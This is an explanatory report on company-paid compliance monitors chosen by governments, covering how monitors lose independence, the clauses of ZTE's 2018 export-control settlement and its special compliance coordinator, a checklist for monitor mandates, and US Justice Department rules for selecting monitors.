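# Government-chosen, company-paid compliance monitors: selection, pay, access, reporting and tenure

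## What a company-paid monitor is and how monitors lose independence

A compliance monitor is an outside person or team that checks a company's compliance with particular rules over a set period and reports to a government or a court. Usually the government chooses the monitor or approves the company's choice, while the company pays the fees and supplies an office. US prosecutors have used monitors since the 1990s, mostly in fraud and bribery cases. The practice has also spread to export control and telecoms security. In 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, chose a monitor for the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In Britain, Huawei paid for and staffed the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), and a board led by British intelligence oversaw it.

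Lawyers call the arrangement a monitorship, and the document that sets the monitor's scope, powers, pay, term and reporting duties is the mandate. Officials have also called monitors "independent consultants", "independent examiners" and, for ZTE, a "special compliance coordinator". Under Justice Department guidance for civil settlements, any third party whose job is to check compliance with the settlement counts as a monitor, even if its title is "trustee" or "auditor".

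### Four parties

The government decides that a company needs a monitor and has the main say in choosing one, but the company signs the contract and pays. Ford and Hess, in *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* (2009), interviewed monitors, regulators and compliance consultants and knew of no case in which a monitor had a contract with the government. The monitor is therefore paid by the company but owes the government a candid report. The public also relies on the monitor's work, but investors, employees and local communities take no part in the negotiations, and monitors' reports, with few exceptions, stay confidential.

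*Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008) gave federal prosecutors what became the standard formula. The monitor is an independent third party, not an employee or agent of the company or the government. The company may not take legal advice from the monitor and remains responsible for designing a working compliance programme. The formula does not specify whom the monitor answers to. Many of the monitors Ford and Hess interviewed had concluded that they ultimately answered only to themselves, constrained by their professional reputation.

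Several other people check companies, and most of them also live on the company's money.

| Role | Who chooses | Who pays | Who receives the findings | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Government, or company with government approval | Company | Government, and usually the company | A set term, commonly one to three years |
| Internal compliance officer | Company | Company | Management and board | Open-ended employment |
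| Financial auditor | Company | Company | Shareholders, as an opinion on the accounts | Year by year, renewable |
| Government inspector | Government | Taxpayers | Government | Visits, under powers set by statute |
| Hired consultant | Company | Company | Company | As long as the company likes |

A company can dismiss its consultant or replace its auditor, but it has no such power over a monitor. *The Corporate Monitor* (Khanna and Dickinson, 2007) examined 25 settlements and found none that expressly gave the company a way to replace its monitor. In practice, the roles are not always distinct. The food company Aurora Foods had to hire an "outside consultant" to advise on its compliance programme, and the Justice Department later listed that adviser as a monitor. One regulator told Ford and Hess that a certificate from the company's own staff was enough where the misconduct was minor and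 the remedy easy to verify, and that a wholly independent monitor was for serious cases that required judgement.

### Why governments use them

Khanna and Dickinson describe the monitor as a kind of subcontractor for supervision. Because the company pays, no legislature has to appropriate money, and the agency can spend its own budget on other cases. Agencies are also short of expertise. A former prosecutor told Ford and Hess that prosecutors' offices lack the experience and skills to judge whether a company is reforming its internal governance.

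Monitors also offer an option between prosecution and leniency. In a deferred prosecution agreement, the government files charges but does not pursue them while the company keeps its promises; in a non-prosecution agreement, it files no charges. Prosecutors had a strong reason to want these agreements after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shut down following its indictment and 28,000 people lost their jobs. Regulators told Ford and Hess that monitors suit the "middle cases", where wrongdoing is widespread but the organisation is not fundamentally corrupt. Companies that plead guilty can also be given a monitor. The German engineering group Siemens admitted bribery in 2008, kept its right to bid for US government contracts and accepted a monitor for four years.

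Khanna and Dickinson doubt that a monitor is always worth the cost, because a fine costs society little and a large enough one should push a company to hire its own compliance expert. They think a monitor makes sense mainly when the harm is so great that an adequate fine would exceed the company's assets or be politically unacceptable, or when a monitor saves more in enforcement resources than it costs. In *Written Statement of Vikramaditya Khanna*, Khanna (2009) told Congress that a supervisor in frequent contact with the company is most valuable where wrongdoing is hard to detect and mistakes have serious consequences. Breaches of export and security rules often fit that description, since a fine cannot recover a stolen design. But one monitor who spoke to Ford and Hess thought monitorships had become a "fall-back position" for prosecutors.

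### From Prudential Securities to the 2026 policy

Courts appointed outside supervisors long before prosecutors did. English chancery judges used special masters by the early sixteenth century, and American judges later used them to oversee the reform of prisons and schools. Between 1982 and 2004 the Justice Department brought at least twenty civil racketeering cases, many against mob-controlled labour unions, and almost all of them led to the appointment of a trustee, monitor or similar overseer.

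Modern monitors come from agreements reached before any verdict. In October 1994, lawyers for the brokerage Prudential Securities and federal prosecutors in New York exchanged letters deferring a prosecution for securities fraud. The company, which had already spent more than $1 billion on investors' claims, agreed to have an independent expert check its compliance. Two years later, the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand settled charges including bid rigging and accepted a monitor with wider authority.

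The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and a 2003 Justice Department memo that gave more weight to companies' cooperation, made monitorships routine. Ford and Hess put the department's total at 44 or more by early 2009, almost all from 2003 or later. Eleven of Khanna and Dickinson's 25 cases involved securities fraud, and one involved unauthorised export of defence articles.

The US Justice Department has since become less inclined to use monitors in criminal cases. Galeotti (2025), in *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, called them a "heavy-handed intervention" for companies that could not otherwise prevent a repeat, and announced a review of every existing monitorship in the Criminal Division. In March 2026 the department adopted a policy for all its criminal offices except antitrust. Mondaq's *2026 Mid-Year Update On DOJ Corporate And White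 Collar Enforcement* (2026) explains that a company that cooperates but narrowly misses the policy's test for voluntary disclosure may receive a non-prosecution agreement with no monitor. Chemerinsky and McCarthy (2026), in *How DOJ Is Approaching Monitorship After Signaling Limits*, read the policy as reserving monitors for limited circumstances. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside AI companies with access close to an employee's, arrived during the same period.

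### Routes to capture

Capture is the process by which a monitor comes to serve the monitored company's interests instead of the public's. The ordinary conditions of the job can cause this even without a bribe.

Monitors can begin to lose independence when they are selected. A Justice Department procedure for criminal cases has the company recommend three candidates. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Morford Memo Morphed* noted that BP's 2012 plea agreement over the Gulf of Mexico oil spill let the company pick its own auditor, subject to the department's approval. A government veto will stop an unqualified candidate but does little about a qualified one whom the company expects to be lenient. Ford and Hess found that candidates often made presentations to the company, which let it judge their personalities as well as their skills.

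The hope of future business also puts pressure on monitors, beyond any single case. The US health department settles many claims of overbilling with agreements under which an outside firm reviews the company's compliance. Firms compete for this work, and PricewaterhouseCoopers has advertised more than 50 such engagements. Nothing suggests that its reviews were lenient, but companies might avoid hiring a reviewer known for being strict.

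Monitors can also lose independence by relying on the company for information. Two 2008 bribery settlements, with AGA Medical and Willbros, barred the monitor from conducting a separate inquiry into past events, which Ford and Hess thought might leave the monitor with only the company's account. Some monitors limited their own information because they saw no need to interview anyone below upper management, while others visited branch offices unannounced.

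The closeness that comes from daily work is harder to prevent with rules, because monitors need some of it. The monitors Ford and Hess interviewed agreed that reform required trust between monitor and company. One defended showing the company a draft report so that it could point out mistakes, but this also lets the company contest a finding before the government has read it. In its 2005 settlement, the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb agreed that the government would receive a preliminary version before the company did.

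The prospect of a later job with the company can influence a monitor before any offer is made. Morford told prosecutors to obtain a promise that the company would not employ or be affiliated with the monitor for at least a year after the monitorship. He was concerned about the monitor's effectiveness during the term, especially in disclosing new misconduct. Such a cooling-off period also covers indirect and subcontracted work. But one regulator told Ford and Hess that it no longer required a multi-year ban in every case, because the ban burdened both the monitor and the company.

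How much these pressures influence monitors in practice is uncertain. Frederick Lacey, a former judge, had been a paid adviser to Bristol-Myers Squibb before he became its monitor, yet he recommended dismissing the chief executive who had hired him. Monitors and regulators told Ford and Hess that integrity and reputation kept monitors honest, but they were partly vouching for themselves, and confidential reports make it hard for monitors to develop a reputation. Khanna also argued that, without a developed market for monitors' services, poor work does little harm to a monitor's reputation.

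### Patronage, overreach and fees

A monitor who is free of the company may still serve someone other than the public. Of 40 monitors on a list that the Justice Department gave Congress in 2008, 30 had worked for the government and 23 had been prosecutors. People were angriest when a US attorney chose John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, for work that could have earned his consulting firm more than $50 million. After that controversy, Morford's memo took the final choice away from individual US attorneys. Monitors defended the choice of former prosecutors to Ford and Hess by saying that they have credibility with the agency, which also helps the company. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, writes in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that lawyers and former prosecutors still predominate in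 2026, even where the underlying failure was in engineering or finance.

Khanna and Dickinson's main criticism is that monitors overreach, which is why they asked whether the monitor was a "new corporate czar". About a third of the agreements they studied gave the monitor broad powers, often in imprecise words, and the monitor's role then tended to expand. At the telecoms company WorldCom, Richard Breeden, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, began by guarding against looting and the destruction of documents and ended up helping to select directors and decide which buyer should get the company. The supervising judge welcomed this and credited him with saving WorldCom tens of millions of dollars. Khanna and Dickinson also cite the dismissals at Bristol-Myers Squibb as a sign of monitors' growing power, though the same dismissals reassure people who worry about capture.

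Fees are the third complaint. The monitor at the University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey had billed $5.8 million after six months, more than the university had allegedly overcharged Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Khanna and Dickinson use an example to trace the problem to incentives. Suppose a company can follow plan A, worth $10 million in profit, or plan B, worth $50 million. Both are lawful, but confirming this takes $2 million of effort for A and $4 million for B. A monitor on a fixed fee will favour A because it is cheaper to check. A monitor whose costs the company covers in full will look into both, but may then spend $100 million on unnecessary inquiries.

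Khanna and Dickinson propose that the most powerful monitors owe shareholders legal duties of loyalty, care and good faith. A year later, Morford took the position that a monitor is not responsible to shareholders at all. These views may differ little in a securities fraud case, since investors are the people the fraud hurt. But export and security rules protect people outside the company, so a duty of loyalty to its owners would come close to making capture a legal obligation. Khanna and Dickinson's other remedies, precise terms and an agency that settles disputes, are easier to apply to export and security cases.

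### Export and security rules in brief

Export controls limit who may receive certain goods, software and technical knowledge. The US rules that BIS administers chiefly concern dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what purpose. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence. Exporting can include sending a file abroad or showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). A foreign company that ships controlled American items from one country to another may also need a licence for the re-export.

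A company complies with export rules by classifying its products, screening its customers, obtaining licences and keeping records, and a monitor tests whether it does these things. The rules also apply to foreign subsidiaries, as Mondaq notes of a recent case involving Bosch. A company that reports a breach only to the export regulator earns no credit with the Justice Department's National Security Division, which handles criminal enforcement.

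Information security means keeping data and systems safe from theft, tampering and disruption. Its basic measures include giving each employee only the access the job requires, logging who opened what, repairing software flaws promptly, and hiring testers to attempt a break-in. For an AI developer, the most valuable data may be the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them has the model. Copying a file may leave only a line in a log, if the company kept the log, whereas an illegal shipment usually leaves invoices and customs forms. A monitor adds to the risk, since every outsider with access is one more person who could leak. A foreign member of the monitor's team may also need a licence to see what the team has come to inspect.

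### The choices in any design

Khanna and Dickinson found that negotiators tended to settle the charges, the fine and the form of the agreement first, and the monitor's terms near the end. Many of the disputes described above began at that late stage. The mandate must specify which rules the monitor checks and what powers the monitor has. Under Morford's test, the monitor's duties should be no broader than necessary to reduce the risk of repeat misconduct, but he warned that a mandate can also be too narrow to be useful. The parties must also decide who nominates candidates, who can reject them, and which past ties disqualify them. Finally, they must set the monitor's rate and budget and decide who approves payment.

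Access covers the sites, records, systems and staff that the monitor can reach without the company's permission. Someone must also check the monitor's work, for instance through a back-check, which is an independent retest of a sample of the monitor's findings. Reporting rules determine who reads a finding first, which findings must go straight to the government, and how much the public learns. Tenure rules must set the length of the term, the conditions for extending it or ending it early, a procedure for removing a bad monitor, and a cooling-off period that begins the day the monitor leaves.

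## Writing the mandate: the ZTE agreement of 2018

In June 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and ZTE put most of these choices in writing in their *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018). About five of its 25 pages cover the monitor, whom the parties called the special compliance coordinator. These clauses are a useful model because the text is public and BIS drafted it after an earlier settlement with ZTE had failed.

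### The settlement that failed

ZTE, based in Shenzhen, makes phones and network equipment and relies on American chips and software. Between January 2010 and March 2016 it shipped $32 million of American network equipment to Iran and made 283 shipments of phones to North Korea. Officials quoted in TRT World's *US fines China's ZTE $1.2B for violating Iran, DPRK sanctions* said its most senior managers knew about the shipments. In March 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, of which it paid $892 million. BIS suspended the other $300 million, along with a seven-year ban on American exports to ZTE, on condition that the company kept its promises. A federal judge in Texas separately appointed a monitor for the criminal case.

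ZTE had deceived investigators for years. In early 2016 a group of employees called the "Contract Data Induction Team" destroyed records of recent Iranian business to hide them from the company's own outside lawyers and forensic accountants. Members signed secrecy agreements with a penalty of 1 million yuan, about $150,000, for breaking them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* describes this scheme and the later lie that ended the first settlement. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE told the government that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees and officials. In February 2018 BIS asked for their job titles, pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and that all but one of the employees concerned had received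 their 2016 bonuses. BIS had received an audit under the plea agreement only weeks earlier, but it learned the truth only when it asked for the records behind ZTE's claims.

BIS activated the ban on 15 April 2018. ZTE argued that no rational company would risk ruin to avoid sending reprimands. BIS replied that ZTE had taken such risks throughout the investigation, and that if paying $892 million had not made it truthful, paying another $300 million was unlikely to. The ban covered even off-the-shelf parts, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement* (2018), and ZTE halted its major operations. President Trump, who was negotiating a trade deal with China, told the Commerce Department to find a way for ZTE to get back into business. TRT World's *White House has deal to lift sanctions on China's ZTE* quoted Commerce Secretary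 Wilbur Ross as saying this would mean "planting people of our choosing into the company" as a compliance unit. BIS approved the new agreement on 8 June.

### Selection, term and removal

Under the 2018 agreement, BIS selects the coordinator within 30 days, and ZTE must retain that person at its own expense. ZTE does not nominate candidates and cannot veto them. This prevents the company from gaining influence over the coordinator through the selection process, since candidates have no reason to please it. But the parties did not list the skills the coordinator needs, and they required independence from ZTE without specifying which past ties would disqualify a candidate.

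BIS also missed its own deadline. It offered the job to Peter Lichtenbaum, a former Commerce official, on 15 August and withdrew the offer two days later. *U.S. Commerce's Ross picks ZTE monitor after rejecting 'Never Trump' lawyer* (Freifeld and Chiacu, 2018) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Ross had learned that Lichtenbaum signed a 2016 letter opposing Trump. Ross then chose Roscoe Howard, a former US attorney in Washington. The department had already lifted the export ban on 13 July (Wiley Rein, *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*, 2018), so ZTE regained its American suppliers about six weeks before it had a coordinator.

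The coordinator serves for the whole ten-year probation, and only BIS can remove him, for unsatisfactory work. ZTE may present reasons for a removal, but BIS makes the final decision and chooses any replacement the same way it chose the first coordinator. ZTE therefore cannot threaten a strict coordinator with dismissal or replace him with a milder one. The long term also means that the coordinator does not have to seek renewal.

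To address the prospect of a later job, the hiring ban prevents ZTE from hiring or retaining the coordinator, his assistants or his professional staff until five years after the order ends. If the order runs its full ten years, the ban will last until June 2033. Morford's minimum for criminal cases was one year. Read literally, however, the clause does not cover an assistant who resigns in the third year and joins ZTE in the fourth, because the five years begin only when the order ends. It also covers individuals but not their firms. Howard was a partner at the law firm Barnes & Thornburg when BIS chose him, and the clause does not expressly stop ZTE from hiring his partners.

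### Money, staff and access

A company that pays its monitor can weaken the work by paying late or by refusing to fund enough people. The parties expected the coordinator to need at least six assistants or professional staff on a regular basis. He can hire as many as are reasonable, with BIS's approval and at ZTE's expense. Late payment may count as a breach of the agreement. The parties did not set an hourly rate or an annual budget, or name anyone to review the bills. BIS's control over staffing limits the cost only indirectly, so the agreement does not resolve the complaint about monitors who run up fees.

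ZTE must also send the coordinator a report on its own compliance spending, certified by its chief financial officer. This makes it harder for the company to cut its compliance department's budget while still paying the coordinator on time.

The access clause covers all personnel, books, records, systems, facilities and technical information related to compliance, at ZTE and its subsidiaries worldwide. Within ten days of the appointment, ZTE had to tell every director, officer and employee about the coordinator's powers and instruct them to cooperate. It must keep the notice on its internal website for the full ten years. ZTE must also store in the United States the records that export rules require, or make them fully accessible from there. These terms reduce the risk that the coordinator will hear only management's account. If anyone obstructs him, he must tell BIS. ZTE may not retaliate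 against him or interfere with his communications with the agency.

ZTE can object to a request that it considers ineffective or too burdensome. It must first raise the objection with the coordinator, and if the two cannot settle it promptly, he notifies BIS, which decides. This protects ZTE from an overreaching coordinator without giving it a way to block him. But the agreement does not require a record of objections that the two settle between themselves, so a coordinator could routinely give way without BIS knowing.

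### Reports and audits

The coordinator reports "equally" to ZTE's chief executive and board and to BIS. He reported at least quarterly in the first year and must report at least every six months after that. BIS can demand extra reports, but ZTE's leaders can only ask for them. If he finds credible evidence of potentially unlawful transactions that ZTE has not reported, he must promptly notify both BIS and the company. Telling the coordinator about a violation does not satisfy ZTE's own duty to report it.

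These terms are meant to keep the company from controlling what the government learns. They do not forbid the coordinator from showing ZTE a draft before BIS sees the report, so the company could still negotiate over wording. Notifying ZTE and BIS at the same time is also risky, because ZTE once had a team for destroying evidence and BIS gets no time to secure the records first.

The agreement also requires nine audits. The first three were the reports due under the criminal plea, and the coordinator conducts the other six, one for each 12-month period after the court monitor's original three-year term. Auditors must substantially follow a sample audit that BIS publishes, so neither ZTE nor the coordinator can pick an easier standard. With each report, ZTE's chief executive and chief legal officer must certify under penalty of perjury that, to the best of their knowledge after reasonable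 inquiry, the company complies. An executive would have had to take personal responsibility for the false letters if the 2017 settlement had required such a certificate for the disciplinary measures.

The nine audits do not cover the whole ten-year probation. According to ZTE's newsletters, the coordinator's third annual audit was in 2023. At one a year, the sixth would have fallen in 2026, about two years before the probation ends. BIS can order additional reports for the remaining period, but the agreement does not require it to.

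### The money and the ban behind the clauses

The agreement gave ZTE a financial reason to follow these clauses. BIS set the civil penalty at $1.761 billion, of which ZTE had already paid $361 million and had to pay another $1 billion within 60 days. ZTE placed the remaining $400 million in escrow at an American bank. If ZTE meets every condition for ten years, BIS waives this sum. If ZTE breaks one, BIS can take all or part of the money, and the bank must pay as soon as it receives the order.

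BIS also suspended a ten-year export ban on the same conditions, which include the audit and reporting duties. It can revoke ZTE's export licences too, and ZTE gave up any administrative appeal if BIS activates the ban. The agreement changed who would receive the coordinator's reports by requiring ZTE to replace both companies' boards within 30 days, dismiss its senior leaders, and create audit committees of independent directors.

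The escrow improves on the 2017 arrangement because BIS does not have to collect the money from a company in Shenzhen and can take a small part of it for a small breach. A full ban is so destructive that a government may not be willing to keep it in place, and in 2018 Washington lifted one after three months. A partial penalty is easier to impose, and the full $400 million is still about a third of ZTE's 2024 profit of $1.16 billion.

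The government's leverage over ZTE does not make the monitor independent. It may even increase the pressure on him, because ZTE could lose the escrow and its American suppliers over his findings, and so has more to gain from a lenient monitor. The stricter the suspended penalties, the more the mandate depends on the clauses about selection, removal, pay and later employment.

### Weak points in the text

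The first problem, which the coordinator's title suggests, is that he helps to shape the compliance programme he assesses. His duties are to "coordinate, monitor, assess, and report on" compliance. Radical Compliance's *FAQs on ZTE's Compliance Settlement* (2018) asked whether this made him in effect the company's chief compliance officer, and whether he would write policies or investigate calls to a hotline. Fox, a lawyer who writes about compliance, called the arrangement a "U.S.-appointed compliance department", which is close to what Ross had proposed in May. Morford's formula for criminal cases leaves the design of the programme to the company so that the monitor does not judge his own work. ZTE has kept its own chief export compliance officer, Lawrence Koh, which lessens the overlap. But Koh told business partners in a letter of late 2018 that ZTE would continue to implement the coordinator's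 recommendations, so when Howard later audited the programme, he was partly auditing his own advice.

Radical Compliance's other objection was that the coordinator has two masters. Formally he does, but BIS has nearly all the power over him. It selects and removes him, rules on disputes and issues guidance, and he must consult it in performing his duties. The U.S. Department of Commerce described Howard's team as "answerable to BIS" when it announced his appointment. A greater danger than shared reporting seems to be that BIS itself may lose interest or come under political pressure. Trump had just overruled the export ban, and Radical Compliance wondered whether he might undermine a coordinator who reported new misconduct. The agreement does not guard against that, since BIS does not have to act on a report.

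The ten-year term frees the coordinator from seeking renewal, but it also gives them a decade of income from ZTE and time to get to know its managers well. The parties could have kept the ten-year probation and required BIS to decide on a set date whether the same person should continue.

The text on legal privilege is the most confusing part of the agreement. Attorney-client and work-product protections shield a client's confidential dealings with its lawyers and the material that lawyers prepare for litigation. The agreement first provides that nothing in it compels a waiver of these protections. In the next sentence, ZTE promises not to assert them over the records, systems and staff that the coordinator seeks to reach. This may mean that he can read privileged documents while ZTE keeps its privilege against everyone else, such as private plaintiffs. But ZTE's lawyers could argue that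 genuine legal advice remains closed to him. The difference matters because ZTE's own legal department drafted the 2011 memorandum on how to evade American export controls.

The parties also left open what happens if a ZTE employee refuses to give the coordinator a file because Chinese law treats it as a state secret. When BIS itself asks for documents, ZTE may withhold such files, but it must state how many it is withholding, describe each one and confirm that it has asked Beijing for permission to release them. The coordinator's access clause contains no such exception or procedure.

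### What is known of Howard's work

Howard had a background typical of American monitors. He had tried more than 100 cases as a federal prosecutor and had served twice as an associate independent counsel. A Commerce spokesman told Freifeld and Chiacu that Howard's staff would include at least one expert in export controls.

Most public information about Howard's work since then comes from ZTE. Koh's 2018 letter mentions visits to many ZTE sites and attendance at training sessions around the world, and says that ZTE delivered its first compliance spending report on 1 November 2018. ZTE's *2025-2026 Export Control Compliance Policy* (2025) shows that Howard was still in post in September 2025. It also lists a website, a telephone line and an email address that employees can use to contact his team directly, so the team can get information without going through management. A March statement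 on ZTE's Australian website (ZTE, 2026) adds that his audits may include unannounced visits.

The newsletters that Koh sends to customers and suppliers contain a little more information. In ZTE's *首席出口管制合规官致业务合作伙伴的季度通讯稿* (2023), he reported that Howard's team had joined the company's activities at a trade fair in Barcelona and had made "positive comments" on its compliance work. Koh met BIS officials twice in Washington in late 2023 to discuss the monitorship, and later wrote of direct exchanges between ZTE, BIS and the coordinator. These contacts may have been proper, but the newsletters also promote compliance software that ZTE sells, so a monitor's praise has commercial value there. ZTE's employees need the compliance department's approval to comment publicly on the coordinator.

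BIS agreed to publish the charges, the agreement and the order, but nobody has to publish the coordinator's reports or audits. ZTE's newsletter for the second quarter of 2026, again titled *首席出口管制合规官致业务合作伙伴的季度通讯稿* (2026), does not mention him. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what he has found, how often ZTE has objected, or how much he has cost.

The suspended penalties may yet be imposed. *China's ZTE may pay more than $1 billion to the US* (Reuters, December 2025) described a Justice Department investigation into suspected foreign bribery, with the latest known act in 2018. One source told Reuters that the Commerce Department was reviewing the same facts to see whether ZTE had broken the 2018 agreement. ZTE confirmed "ongoing communications" with the Justice Department (Rubenfeld, *ZTE in 'ongoing communications' with US DOJ over foreign bribery allegations*, 2025). The case is a poor test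 of Howard's performance because his mandate covers export controls, not corruption, and it is not public whether he contributed to the review.

### A checklist for any mandate

The list below keeps the ZTE terms that work and fills the gaps described above.

- Name the laws, business units and subsidiaries that the monitor checks. State that the company designs and runs its compliance programme and the monitor only tests it.
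- Let the government choose the monitor, by a fixed date. List the required expertise and the past ties that disqualify a candidate.
- Keep the sanctions in force until the monitor has started work.
- Make clear that the monitor is not an employee, agent or lawyer of the company, and that the company cannot claim privilege over the monitor's documents.
- Fix the length of the term, and set a date at which the government must decide whether the same person should continue.
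- Allow only the government to remove the monitor, for stated causes and with written reasons.
- Have the government approve the rate, the annual budget and the number of staff. Treat late payment as a breach.
- Grant access to all relevant people, sites, systems and records. Notify every employee, and give them a confidential way to reach the monitor.
- Specify whether the monitor may read legal advice and who else may then see it. Require a list of anything the company withholds under foreign secrecy law.
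- Let the government settle disputes, and have the monitor log every objection, including those that the company drops or the monitor accepts.
- Send each report to the government and the company on the same day, with no earlier draft for the company. Allow the monitor to go to the government alone when there is a risk that evidence will disappear.
- Require an audit for every year of the term, and have senior officers certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Give someone else the audit of anything the monitor helped to design.
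- Publish a summary of each audit, and forbid the company to quote the monitor's opinions to customers.
- Start the cooling-off period for each person on the day that person leaves, continue it for several years after the monitorship ends, and extend it to the monitor's firm.
- Hold part of the penalty in escrow, let the government draw on it in stages, and keep a heavier sanction for serious breaches.

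## Choosing the monitor

In most US criminal settlements, the company draws up a shortlist and prosecutors choose from it. ZTE had two American monitors at once, and neither was chosen this way. A federal judge in Dallas appointed a lawyer of his own choice for the criminal case, and BIS later picked Howard for the export settlement without asking the company for names. A government could also license a pool of monitors and assign them by lot.

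### Who gains influence

A company that writes the shortlist can consider dozens of qualified people and propose the three it expects to be most lenient. Candidates know this, so they have reason to maintain a good reputation among companies and the defence lawyers who advise them. *Corporate Crime* (Larence, 2009), a review for the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, examined how monitors were selected. By then, prosecutors had completed four selections under Morford's 2008 memo, and in all four the company had either picked the monitor, subject to approval, or supplied the candidates' names.

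Morford also allowed the reverse order, in which the government names at least three acceptable people and the company picks one. The company then cannot look beyond that list for a lenient monitor, but it can still choose the most lenient person on it.

If the government chooses alone, influence passes to the official who makes the decision. Larence reported that when Justice Department officials found candidates themselves, they generally relied on people they knew or on colleagues' recommendations. A company under threat of indictment is poorly placed to object. Politics can also decide the choice, as when Ross dropped Lichtenbaum over a letter about Trump. An official who personally picked a monitor has some incentive to believe that the monitor is doing well.

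A court seems like a neutral choice because a judge has no enforcement budget to protect and no business with the company, but the judge decides alone and need not follow any procedure for finding candidates. Lawyers may also hesitate to object because they have to argue the rest of their case before the same judge.

Under random assignment, nobody can steer a case to a particular monitor, so a monitoring firm gains nothing from a reputation for leniency. An experiment with pollution auditors in India tested random assignment together with changes to the auditors' pay. Random assignment would shift influence to whoever writes the licence conditions, which also matters for proposals to license AI verifiers. The harder problem is finding enough candidates, because a lottery needs several who all suit the case. Larence described one selection that took 15 months and two that were still unfinished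 after more than 17, because the department could not find people with the right experience and resources and no conflict of interest. Other selections had taken about two months on average.

### How the Justice Department's rules developed

In September 2007 Christopher Christie, then US attorney for New Jersey, chose Ashcroft, his former superior, to monitor Zimmer Holdings, a maker of artificial joints accused of bribing surgeons. The appointment led to Morford's memo. Linda Sanchez, who chaired a congressional hearing on the subject in March 2008, put the expected fees at between $28 million and $52 million. She said she had learned from the press that Christie gave no public notice and invited no bids (House Judiciary Committee, *Deferred Prosecution*, 2008). She also described a "hodge-podge of approaches" elsewhere. In some settlements prosecutors chose the monitor, in others the company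 did, and in at least three a court played a significant part.

Ashcroft denied any conflict of interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ashcroft No conflict over monitoring deal* (2008) quoted his reply that the monitorship "did not cost taxpayers one thin dime". That was part of the problem, because with Zimmer paying, nobody in government had much reason to look for a cheaper candidate. A Republican committee member read out a newspaper report that outside lawyers thought the fees were not out of line, but that did not answer the complaint about how Christie had chosen Ashcroft.

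The department sent the committee Morford's memo less than 24 hours before the hearing. Morford forbade US attorneys and heads of division to choose, accept or veto a monitor on their own. Each office had to set up its own committee with an ethics adviser, a senior supervisor and at least one other experienced prosecutor, and to consider at least three candidates where practicable. The Deputy Attorney General's office had to approve the choice. Prosecutors also had to turn down anyone whose ties to the company would lead a reasonable person to question their impartiality.

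Larence found that prosecutors followed these rules but kept poor records. In one case the Deputy Attorney General gave approval by telephone and nobody wrote it down, so the department later had to track down the people on the call, one of whom had since left. In August 2009 the department introduced a checklist to record how and why prosecutors selected each monitor.

Later memos kept Morford's structure. In 2009 the Criminal Division adopted a procedure in which the company proposes three candidates, and its 2018 memo closely followed that procedure, according to Mondaq. At the time, JD Supra reported that about one in three corporate settlements over the previous five years had involved a monitor. In 2023 the division extended the requirements for the monitor to the monitor's whole team, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations* explains,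 and lengthened the ban on later employment from two years to three. The same year, US attorneys' offices adopted a common policy, *Monitor Selection for Corporate Criminal Enforcement*. *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) set a policy for antitrust prosecutors, in which the company again proposes three candidates.

Galeotti's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (May 2025) replaced the division's earlier memos, though not Morford's. It asked companies for three to five candidates and returned the employment ban to two years. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists cost limits and compulsory meetings between company, monitor and prosecutors among the main changes. Interviewers must also consider whether a candidate's plan is cost-efficient and avoids burdening the business.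 This responds fairly to the complaints about fees, but it could also favour the candidate who intends to look least closely.

Since then the department has done more to limit the use of monitors than to change how it picks them. Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy For All Criminal Matters* notes that Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche called the overuse of monitors a problem in December 2025. The Fraud Section, which handles many of the largest corporate cases, imposed five monitorships in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024 and one in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Building trust from day one*. With so few appointments, fewer people will learn the work, and prosecutors may find it harder to fill a shortlist.

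By July 2026 every office that prosecutes corporate crime had published a selection policy, according to the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*. Each selection committee must include an ethics official, and a written memorandum must confirm that neither the committee's members nor the monitor has a conflict of interest. In October 2026 the department gave one section of its new Fraud Division primary responsibility for checking that companies keep their settlement promises. The National Law Review's *DOJ Announces New Directive Centralizing Corporate Enforcement* reports no change to the selection of monitors.

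### The current procedure

In the Criminal Division, prosecutors must first persuade their section chief and the head of the division that the case needs a monitor at all. The settlement must then describe the qualifications required, the selection process, the monitor's scope and term, and a way to replace the monitor. From there Galeotti's memo sets out these steps, which the parties should try to finish within 60 business days of signing:

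1. The company has 20 business days to propose three to five candidates and say which it prefers. It also certifies that it will not employ or be affiliated with the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship.
2. Each candidate certifies that he or she has not worked for or represented the company in the past two years, and has no financial interest in it and no relationship with it, its affiliates or its staff. Candidates who have clients in other matters before the same prosecutors must obtain those clients' consent or stop representing them.
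3. The prosecutors on the case interview every candidate. They assess expertise, independence, resources and the proposed plan of work. If the names are unsatisfactory they ask for others, and if the company cannot or will not produce acceptable ones they may draw up their own list for it to consider.
4. They recommend one candidate in a written memorandum that includes the arguments against the choice and a description of the other candidates. Every government lawyer involved signs a conflict-of-interest certificate.
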